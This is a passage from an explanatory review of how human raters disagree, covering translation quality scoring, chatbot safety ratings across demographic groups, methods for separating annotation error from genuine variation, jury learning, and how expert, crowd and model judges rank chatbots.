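In the third row, A's average is (7 × 2.0 + 3 × 1.0) / 10, or 1.70. B looks better only because the lenient translator rated most of its versions. An organiser who hands out versions at random can easily produce this imbalance.

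Riley and colleagues compared random assignment with two stricter rules. One gave each translator equal numbers of versions from every system, though possibly from different documents. The other gave all versions of a document to the same translator, who still saw them one at a time. Compared with random assignment, keeping the versions together roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for German and greatly improved it for Chinese, and it helped at every study size from about 20 documents to 181. Equal numbers from each system also helped a great deal, but usually less. That rule evens out differences in how strict translators are overall, but a translator who is especially strict about legal texts might still rate one system's contract and another system's recipe, which would put the first system at a disadvantage.

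The most stable way to divide the work among the translators differed by language. German rankings were most stable when the translators had equal workloads, while Chinese rankings were most stable when the workloads were as uneven as the data allowed, with one translator rating almost all of each half of the documents.

Riley and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese translators ranking the systems similarly over many documents, though they differed on individual ones. Any translator who rated a large share would therefore produce much the same ranking. The simulation may have exaggerated the effect, because only three translators were available for each half. Two lopsided studies are assigned the same two people about one time in nine, and their results are then almost certain to match. The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with training and clear guidelines. The Chinese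 result shows that one annotator can be enough when annotators share an overall ranking, but an organiser who hires only one cannot check whether they do.

### A second rating or more documents

For a fixed number of ratings, studies that rated each version once were consistently more stable than studies that rated each version twice but covered half as many documents. The researchers drew new documents for every simulated study, because otherwise the double-rated studies would have had twice as many ratings in common and looked more stable than they were.

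The result suggests that the systems' relative quality varied more between documents than between translators. It applies to experienced professionals marking errors, and Riley and colleagues warn that other kinds of rating may behave differently. It also doesn't support hiring a single translator, because several people still shared the documents.

### Adjusting for severity

An organiser can also correct for severity after collecting the ratings. A simple method is to rescale each translator's points so that all the translators have the same average. In the invented example with separately assigned versions, the harsh translator averages 2.12 points and the lenient one 1.14. Rescaling both to the overall average of 1.63 gives A 1.51 points and B 1.75, so A, the better system, ranks first again.

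The correction assumes that each translator received work of about the same quality. If the harsh translator had rated all of A's versions and the lenient one all of B's, rescaling would give both systems 1.6 points and erase A's advantage. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) cites Rebecca Knowles's 2021 finding that adjustment can do harm in some settings.

The z-score was the most effective of the three adjustments in the 2024 study. It subtracts a translator's average from each of their ratings and divides the result by the standard deviation of their ratings, which also evens out differences in how widely translators spread their scores. It helped considerably after random assignment, and for Chinese an adjustment could fully make up for not keeping versions together. The z-score usually added little when versions were kept together and workloads were equal, so Riley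 and colleagues recommend it only weakly.

Another adjustment gave more weight to translators who found more errors, on the theory that experts seldom mark false errors but often miss real ones. It did little to improve stability.

### A second translator checks the marks

Riley and colleagues (2025) found support for the theory about missed errors when they asked professional translators to review completed sets of MQM marks. The reviewers could delete marks, change them or add new ones. They did not know whether the marks were their own or came from another translator or software. The table gives the results as percentages of the original marks, first for translations from Chinese into English, then for those from English into German.

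| Reviewer's action | Own marks | Another translator's marks | Software's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11% / 10% | 25% / 21% | 29% / 25% |
| Changed | 8% / 6% | 13% / 12% | 23% / 28% |
| Kept | 81% / 83% | 62% / 67% | 48% / 48% |
| Added | 30% / 41% | 59% / 55% | 174% / 202% |

Even when reviewing their own work, translators added three or four times as many marks as they deleted. To test whether reviewers trusted existing marks too readily, the researchers planted false major errors on words that no translator had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these unchanged in the Chinese-to-English task and 25% in the English-to-German task. One English-to-German reviewer left 79% unchanged, so a single annotator can also fail at checking someone else's work.

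Reviewing the marks made separate groups of translators agree more often about which of two translations was better, or whether they were equally good. For German, agreement rose from about 57% between two unreviewed sets of marks to about 65% between two reviewed sets. For translations from Chinese, it rose from about 53% to 57%.

When translators had reviewed only one of the two sets, agreement rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points if the original translator did the review and 2.9 points if another translator did. A project with only one annotator can therefore get about two-thirds of the benefit by having that annotator review their own work.

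A reviewer sees the first translator's marks before rating, so their two sets of marks differ less than they would if both had rated independently. Reviewing also takes extra time, unless software supplies the first set of marks. Starting from software's marks instead of none reduced rating time by 12% for translations from Chinese and 2% for German, and still improved the ratings.

### How the translation conference rates systems now

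The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes Error Span Annotation (ESA), a cheaper method related to MQM. Annotators mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then score each segment from 0 to 100. In 2025, each segment received two ratings in most language pairs, but only one in the two pairs that still used MQM. All ESA annotators also rated one shared batch, which lets the organisers estimate each annotator's severity and reliability.

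On that common batch, the correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. It reached 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, probably because the differences between versions were obvious. Many systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Nine of the 19 versions scored below 4 out of 100, while the human translation scored 78.5.

For Czech to German and English to Czech, the published table lists a single annotator and no agreement figure. Kocmi and colleagues describe the annotators for these languages as a group of linguists, researchers and students, so the single annotator listed may be an account that several people shared. If the count is right, one person supplied all 8,691 ratings for Czech to German, about 195 hours of work at the recorded pace. That person's tastes could then have decided the order of systems with close scores, such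 as those in second and fourth place, which were 1.4 points apart.

A researcher who checked the Serbian ratings also found that some systems had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Annotators had marked every word in these segments as an error, but their scores ranged from 10 to 90. When annotators penalise the same fault so differently, the organiser needs to decide before rating begins how much it should count.

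WMT (2026) announced a switch to contrastive evaluation, in which annotators see several systems' translations at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the method on 97 English segments, using Japanese translations by nine systems and a human translator. They recommend showing three translations side by side. Showing three instead of one reduced the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

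Showing three versions barely changed the ranking's stability, which went from 0.802 to 0.813. Stability was measured by comparing rankings based on part of the ratings with the ranking based on all of them, so it does not measure whether other translators would agree. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside a stronger version. Random grouping spreads this small penalty across the systems.

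WMT also planned to rate nearly all submitted systems while adjusting the number of ratings as results came in. The 2026 findings paper, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", so the organisers evidently adopted both changes. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026) proposes one way to do this: choose the next system to rate with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 20 systems, the leader would receive about 28% of the ratings and the last system 1.4%, instead of 5% each.

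This gives a more reliable answer about the best systems and a less reliable one about the rest. Annotators also no longer rate every system on the same texts, so the researchers make the averages comparable by estimating the missing ratings with a model that adds a system's quality to the difficulty of the text. The model has no term for the annotator's harshness. If one translator rates all the selected versions of a text, the model counts that translator's harshness as part of the text's difficulty, and the comparison remains fair. If different translators rate those versions at different stages, a harsh translator can again make the better system look worse.

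## Safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and whether disagreement is error

Two careful raters may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe because they find different things harmful. They often have nothing to check their judgments against, whereas translators can check many disputed errors against a dictionary or the source text. To study such disagreements, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected many more ratings per conversation than the three to five that most projects collect. For the part called DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations.

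The conversations came from people told to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. About 22% of the conversations concerned race, 14% politics and 10% gender. Experts considered more than 40% of the conversations benign.

Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made that rater's overall rating "unsafe." Under this rule, a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions at random would call 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Raters spent a median of two minutes on each conversation, and at that pace 350 conversations take nearly 12 hours.

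Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% and unsure 6%. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, analysed the same ratings and found alphas of about 0.17 for most large groups of raters. With that mix of answers, an alpha of 0.17 means two raters disagreed on the overall rating of roughly 44% of the conversations. According to AIhub's *NeurIPS2023 invited talk Lora Aroyo on data quality and diversity* (2024), "safe" and "unsafe" received very similar numbers of votes in around 20% of conversations, so a single rater would be about as likely to call one of these safe as unsafe.

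The crowd's majority label also differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts labeled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd labeled them safe, and the reverse happened on 4%. This imbalance suggests that the two groups applied different standards. The experts had reason to be stricter, since they write the guidelines for safety raters. One expert first assigned each label, and five others then verified it. Those five may have deferred to the existing label, as some translators did when they reviewed planted errors.

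### How much the groups differed

In one conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The gaps were smaller by gender (61% of women and 55% of men) and by age (67% of the oldest group and 55% of the youngest).

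If these percentages hold in the wider population, a majority vote of five Black raters would label the reply unsafe 84% of the time, and a majority vote of five White raters would do so 25% of the time. Larger panels would widen the gap, and the choice of rater pool would affect the result more than the number of votes.

However, Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration. With only 23 Black and 25 White raters, chance alone could produce a gap this wide in a few of the 350 conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore looked for patterns across all the conversations. They compared agreement within a group to agreement between its members and everyone else. If a group has a shared outlook, its members should agree more with one another than with outsiders, so the ratio of within-group to outside agreement should exceed 1.

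| Group (number of raters) | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (47) | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women (57) | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Millennials (28) | 0.189 | 0.179 | 1.05 |
| Black raters (23) | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White raters (25) | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Latine raters (22) | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14* |
| Latine women (12) | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20* |
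| White men (9) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26* |
| White women (16) | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75* |
| Asian women (9) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54* |

An asterisk marks a ratio significant at the 5% level. To test significance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and counted how often a random group produced an equally extreme ratio. Neither gender nor age had a significant effect alone, and among the ethnic groups only Latine raters (a gender-neutral term for people of Latin American descent) stood out. Combining ethnicity with gender revealed larger differences. White men, for example, chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while raters overall chose it less than twice as often.

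Some of these results are fragile, because with 20 groups tested, about one would reach significance by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only the ratio for White men remained significant. There were nine of them, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than with other people.

The relevant groups also depend on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on D3, a dataset in which more than 4,000 people from eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media comments, and found that age and region both had significant effects. An organiser who chose raters based only on DICES-350 might have neglected age.

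### What the multilevel models add

Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with its companion, DICES-990, whose raters came from India and the United States, for a total of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. They used multilevel models, a kind of regression that gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline, so that one strict person's 350 ratings are not treated as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group.

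Ethnicity and gender again had little clear effect separately, but had a clear effect in combination. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to call one unsafe. This may help explain why the Asian women in DICES-350 agreed so little with one another, if that category included women from both backgrounds.

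Ratings also depended on the severity of the conversation. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, the increase was only 11 percentage points. But the data included only ten Indigenous raters, and some estimates for them are very uncertain. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference.

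The paper also reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself about the direction. Its results section associates older raters with fewer "safe" ratings, while its discussion describes younger raters as more likely to answer "unsafe". The effect needs checking against the data before anyone relies on it.

The model explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings using only the identities of the rater and the conversation. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Demographics could still matter despite this small gain, because each rater's baseline already includes any strictness they share with their group. The added variables explained about 28% by themselves, but the share due to demographics is probably well below that. Collection phase had the largest effect of these variables, partly because the last phase deliberately included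 more unsafe conversations.

Critics object that demographic groups predict individual ratings poorly, and the agreement figures in DICES-350 support this objection. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) also supports it, finding that adding demographic groups to a model of individual annotators did not significantly improve its predictions of toxicity ratings. In contrast, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected ratings of AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts from a similarly diverse pool of raters, calls demographics a crucial proxy for different viewpoints.

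Both positions can be right, because predicting one person's rating is a different problem from recruiting a fair pool. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another consider a reply unsafe. An analyst who knows someone's group can guess that person's rating correctly only 60% of the time, little better than chance. Yet if each group supplied a large panel, the majority would almost always rate the reply safe in the first and unsafe in the second. An organiser therefore has good reason to recruit from both groups, but no reason to treat one member's rating as the view of the whole group.

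### Opinion, carelessness and vague instructions

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against treating disagreement between annotators as a defect. Their list of seven "myths" of annotation includes the beliefs that every item has one correct label and that one annotator is enough. They held that a rating depends on the person, the content and the question, so disagreement may come from an ambiguous text or a badly chosen set of answers as well as from a poor annotator. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, used the more neutral term "human label variation" and argued that researchers should keep the variation when they build and test systems. In the lynching conversation, for instance, a gold label of "unsafe" would hide the fact that a third of the raters called the reply safe.

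Still, some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when crowd workers rushed through the stories for Karpinska and colleagues. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

Removing careless raters can also discard sincere opinions. To find unreliable raters in the DICES data, the researchers looked for unusual working times, repeated answers, and abnormally high rates of disagreement with other raters. The last criterion would also flag someone with a rare but sincere view. The researchers reduced this risk by inspecting each suspect's answers before removing anyone, but they could still mistake an unfamiliar view for carelessness.

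Vague instructions also cause disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2022) divided 60 annotators into three equal groups, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets for hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among people who answered according to their own feelings and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The third group was asked whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech but received no guidelines. Its kappa was 0.15, so the impersonal wording alone did not improve agreement.

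The experiment shows that an organiser can eliminate most disagreement about hate speech by writing rules, but not that the disagreement was error. The annotators with guidelines agreed about how to apply somebody else's definition, but they might still have disagreed about whether it was a good one. Röttger and colleagues advise organisers to decide in advance whether they want annotators' own opinions. A company that enforces a written policy should suppress personal opinion, while a researcher who studies what people find hateful should invite it.

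DICES falls somewhere between the two. Its 16 questions name particular kinds of harm, as a policy would, but the researchers treat the answers as evidence of people's differing views of safety. Two raters who disagree may differ about what is harmful or only about whether a question covers the case. Fixed lists of harms may also miss part of what raters object to. In *Just a Strange Pic*, a study of the reasoning behind safety ratings of AI-generated images, Wang, Díaz and colleagues note that such judgments also involve personal, social and cultural perceptions of harm.

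### Collecting many labels

Researchers have developed several ways to separate annotation errors from differences in perspective, mostly on a task called natural language inference. Annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Everyday language can make the answer debatable. For example, one annotator may think "He's a bad lot" implies that he is dishonest, while another may answer that bad people can be honest.

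With five labels, a three-to-two split could come from two annotators making mistakes or from a population that is evenly divided. More labels help distinguish these cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected about 50 ratings for each of roughly 500 sentence pairs. Annotators used a sliding scale instead of three fixed answers. If annotators share the same view and differ only in precision, their ratings should form a single hump. For about one pair in five, the ratings fitted two humps better than one, which suggests two competing readings.

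Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items in ChaosNLI. For natural language inference, they chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the original one on a quarter to a third of these items, depending on the source. That is about what chance would produce. When 60% of a population prefers one of two labels, a vote of five people picks the other label 32% of the time.

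A hundred labels can show that people are divided but not why, since ratings may also split into two groups when half the annotators misunderstand the instructions. Collecting that many labels is too expensive for most projects, but researchers can use a dataset like DICES to simulate cheaper designs by drawing a few ratings at a time.

### Asking the same person again

A cheaper check is to have the same annotator label the same items again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier work on language and found that researchers rarely report whether annotators agree with themselves. In their own experiments on four tasks, annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. The rate was similar, about 20%, among Karpinska's teachers, who reconsidered only their most disputed ratings.

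This figure can serve as a baseline for disagreement between people. Suppose a task has two possible labels, and each annotator changes 25% of their own labels on a retest because of random slips. Two annotators with identical views will then also disagree on 25% of items. If two annotators disagree on 35% instead, their settled views must differ on about 20% of items. Slips make them disagree on a quarter of the 80% where they share a view, and agree on a quarter of the 20% where they do not.

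The calculation assumes that slips are random and that raters don't remember their first answers. Remembering would make them look more consistent than they are. A retest also cannot detect errors that a rater repeats, such as those caused by misunderstanding what the label "unsafe" includes. Someone who marks every conversation as safe without reading it would appear perfectly consistent. Raters may also change an answer after thinking harder about it, and the retest would record this as inconsistency.

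### Asking for reasons

For the VariErr dataset, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and explain every label, which produced 1,933 explanations. In a second round, all four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgments. A label counted as an error if the annotator who had chosen it now rejected all of their own reasons for it. If that annotator still accepted at least one reason, the label counted as legitimate variation, even when the other annotators disagreed.

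Unlike an average retest score or an agreement coefficient, this procedure assesses individual items. An annotator who overlooked the word "not" will probably notice the mistake when rereading the explanation. But annotators may defend a bad label because they wrote the reason for it, or repeat a misunderstanding. The method is also laborious, with almost four explanations and more than 15 judgments for each sentence pair.

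Explanations can also show whether the differences between annotators last. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written a given label and explanation. The annotators' labels already differed somewhat, with pairwise kappas of 0.31 to 0.41, and one annotator chose "neutral", the label for an open question, more often than the others.

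The researchers converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the part that reflected the two sentences being annotated. They trained a classifier on 250 items and tested it on the other 250. The classifier identified the right annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each item and leaves the annotator's habits.

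Random carelessness could not produce such recognisable patterns, but a stable habit does not necessarily reflect a different perspective. One of the four annotators wrote longer explanations than the others, and people can differ in that way while agreeing about every sentence. Chen and colleagues tested whether style explained the patterns by removing the components that simple style features could predict, and the annotators remained almost perfectly recognisable. Their manual profiles also describe different approaches to the task, such as how an annotator handles uncertainty or missing information. Even so, a stable habit can be an error, as when an annotator always misapplies the same rule. The study covers only two datasets with four annotators each, so it is unclear how easily software could tell hundreds of people apart.

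Chen and colleagues then trained language models to imitate each annotator. On VariErr, the small model Qwen3 matched the chosen annotator's label 64% of the time after training on that person's past annotations, and 47% of the time without them.

### Choosing the jury

If software can predict how particular people would label a new text, a developer can decide whose predicted ratings should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built such a classifier for toxic online comments in *Jury Learning*. Their dataset had 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators had also stated their gender, ethnicity, politics and other characteristics. When any score of 1 or more was counted as toxic, pairs of annotators disagreed on whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time.

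The system works much like software that recommends films, except that it predicts how toxic a person would find a comment instead of how much they would enjoy a film:

1. A language model turns the new comment into numbers that represent its content.
2. A second network combines these with what it has learned about each annotator and the groups to which that annotator belongs, and predicts each person's score.
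3. The user specifies a jury, for example twelve people with equal numbers of women and men.
4. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats and averages their predicted scores.
5. It repeats the draw to obtain 100 juries of the same composition, and takes the median of their averages as the verdict.

Drawing many juries prevents one badly predicted annotator from deciding the result. It also shows how much the verdict depends on which members of a group are chosen. The user can change the jury's makeup to suit the subject, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns women.

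A jury's composition can decide a close case. Suppose the system predicts an average score of 1.4 from one group and 0.7 from another. A jury with six members of each averages 1.05, so the comment counts as toxic. Replacing one member of the first group with one from the second lowers the average to 0.99, and the comment no longer counts as toxic. The system can automatically search for the smallest changes that reverse a verdict, so the user can see how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

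Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on comments that the system had not been trained on. An ordinary classifier, which gives one score per comment, had an average error of 0.90 points in predicting individual annotators' ratings. The error fell to 0.81 with a version of jury learning that used only the annotators' groups, and to 0.61 with the full version, which also used information about the individual annotator. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which is further evidence that demographics are a weak substitute for a person's own ratings.

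The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for White annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. When predicting the average rating of ten actual annotators, jury learning was off by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41. An error of 0.27 is still far larger than the margin in the example above, so a close verdict may change because of a prediction error rather than the choice of jurors.

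The researchers recruited 18 moderators from online communities to see what juries people would choose, and analysed the juries of 16. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the ordinary classifier's. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments where the decision changed than about the rest (46.4% versus 37.2%).

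The 13.6% combines two effects, because Gordon and colleagues changed the composition of the jury and the prediction method at the same time. The new method is more accurate even when the annotators stay the same. Running jury learning with the dataset's original mix of annotators would have separated the two effects.

An obvious objection is that somebody must choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. A company might also blame the jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility. The researchers recommend that organisations publish the jury's composition and let the people affected challenge it, much as lawyers in American courts can contest the removal of a juror.

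A majority vote still involves a choice about whose judgments count. The annotators of the original dataset were in effect a jury that was 74% White, although nobody had selected them as one. Jury learning makes deliberate manipulation easier, but it also lets outsiders see what a different jury would have decided, if the company gives them access.

The choice of jurors is also limited by who rated the original texts. For about 4% of the seats in the moderators' juries, the dataset contained too few people with the requested combination of characteristics, so the researchers had to leave those seats out. The system also cannot distinguish thoughtful ratings from careless ones. Random slips largely disappear when it learns from many ratings, but if an annotator repeats a misunderstanding, the system will reproduce it as accurately as a considered opinion. Filtering and retesting annotators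 is therefore still necessary before including them in a jury.

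## Experts and crowd workers choose between chatbot answers

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and collect very large numbers of these choices. They can pay crowd workers to make them, or pay more for experts. When both groups have rated the same answers, researchers can check how much the choice between two answers and the ranking of whole systems depend on who did the rating.

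### From choices to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has gathered one of the best-known collections of pairwise choices. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, with only one vote for each pair of answers.

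A model's win rate is the share of its contests that it wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. Win rates mislead when some models face weaker opponents than others, so Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a score. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If chatbot A scores one point higher than B, and B scores one point higher than C, then A should beat B in 73% of contests and C in 88%. The site's software chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

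To check the visitors' votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 contests for each of two pairs of models. The students spent three to five minutes on each contest and looked up facts. They agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 90% of the time for one pair and 79% for the other. GPT-4-Turbo beat the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of the visitors' votes, 87% of one student's votes and 89% of the other's.

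The researchers think the visitors missed some factual errors. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If careful readers would choose GPT-4-Turbo 90% of the time and one vote in ten is reversed by mistake, its win rate falls to 82%, which makes the gap between the models look smaller but doesn't change which one wins.

### Two experts and two crowd workers

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts rated each comparison on a five-point scale. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that the four annotators worked independently and judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall preference.

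The dataset's creators assumed that annotators within each group do not vary. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested this assumption and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements may be mild, such as a tie against a slight preference. Still, a developer who hired only one of the experts would have received different labels for about half the comparisons from the other.

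Comparing the experts with the crowd workers is harder because a group of two has no majority when its members disagree. The two groups named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule for such splits. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

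Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, since comparisons that produce unanimous verdicts are probably easier than the others. But the figure does not prove that experts and crowd workers have different tastes. If everyone in both groups had an 80% chance of favoring the same answer in each comparison, both groups would be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and would pick opposite winners on 11% of those, even though the groups were identical. Jha does not report whether an expert disagrees with a crowd worker more often than with another expert, which would be a better test.

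Despite these disagreements, the experts' and crowd workers' labels put the six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, a set of difficult multi-turn questions, by comparing the ratings of the benchmark's creators with those of recruited experts. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, but again ranked six models identically.

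The rule for resolving split votes seldom affected the ranking. Under four of the five rules that Jha tried on MultiPref, experts and crowd workers produced identical rankings. The fifth, which preferred answer A to a tie and a tie to answer B, changed the positions of four of the six models. Jha attributes the change to the rule itself, because labels in the dataset favour B far more often than A.

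### How opposite verdicts cancel

Suppose a model is in 1,000 comparisons, and experts and crowd workers pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If each group picks the model in 46 of those 92, its win rate is the same with either group. If each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the two win counts will typically differ by about ten, or one percentage point. But if crowd workers pick the model in 60 and experts pick it in 32, perhaps because crowd workers like its style, its win rate is 2.8 points higher with crowd workers.

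In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all six models appeared equally often, random disagreement at the rates Jha measured would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point. The two groups therefore probably differed somewhat in which models they preferred, but not by enough to change the models' ranking.

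*VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, reports a similar contrast between individual votes and rankings. In a sample of contests, excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. The correlation between the users' ranking and the experts' was 0.87.

Judging errors can distort rankings, depending on which pairs they affect. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated several judges that each agreed with people 60% of the time but differed in which pairs they tended to get wrong. Judges that erred mostly on closely matched pairs still ranked the competitors well, while those that erred more often on widely separated pairs ranked them much worse.

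Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems. All five agreed poorly with the human votes on individual contests, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.30, but two of them put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. A third, GPT-6 Luna, matched the voters' order on only 21 pairs. It strongly favoured systems made by Anthropic, and using more contests would not remove that bias.

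### Six models or ten

The identical rankings in MultiPref also depended on how far apart the models were. Two neighbouring models swap places if a change of annotators helps the lower one by more than the gap between them. Jha assumed that the difference between two models' shifts follows a bell curve and estimated its standard deviation at 2.6 points.

The best and worst of the six models were about 20 points apart. Jha calculated the chance that at least one model would move if more models were spaced evenly across this range. The chance for a single pair in the table follows from the same assumptions.

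| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

More models mean narrower gaps and more pairs that could swap. With ten models there are nine neighbouring pairs, so the chance that none swaps is roughly 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 0.14.

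The real gaps were uneven, however. Jha estimates that one pair, only 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping, which is already more than the 28% for the whole ranking. Applying the same formula to the real gaps gives a risk of about 60% for the whole ranking. Jha also resampled the comparisons, found that at least one model moved in 28% of the samples, and treats the match as support for the formula. But the resampling used the real gaps while the formula used even ones, so the match looks like a coincidence.

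The figure for ten models is also uncertain, because it is based on the shifts of only six models and assumes that adding four more would not widen the range. If ten models kept gaps of 4 points, the risk would be about 45%. Jha expects real leaderboards to be more crowded than the calculation assumes, which would raise the risk. The calculation also counts any swap as a failure, much like the all-or-nothing measure in the translation study. A single swap between neighbours among ten models leaves 44 of the 45 pairs in the same order, and hardly matters unless somebody has to choose between those two models.

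### Model judges agree more with the crowd

Developers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. They usually justify this by how often the judge agrees with human labels, which depends on whose labels they use. Jha showed three freely available models a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with each pair of answers in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

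| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference | Verdicts reversed by changing the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

All three differences are statistically significant, but they shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points in the analysis that Jha had planned as the main one, which includes the inconsistent verdicts. In that analysis, the margins of error around the differences extend to zero for two of the three judges.

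Jha at first attributed the difference between the groups to random noise in the labels. If that were the cause, a more consistent judge should show a larger difference, but the most consistent judge in the table shows the smallest, so Jha withdrew the explanation. In the planned analysis, however, the second judge has the largest difference and there is no such pattern, so the evidence against the noise explanation is weak too. Jha now suggests that the judges may have learned crowd workers' preferences during training, but could not test this without knowing what data their developers used.

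Changing the answer format caused more instability than the choice of human labels. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge had to answer, the judge repeated its earlier verdict on just 47% of 500 comparisons.

### Why people prefer different answers

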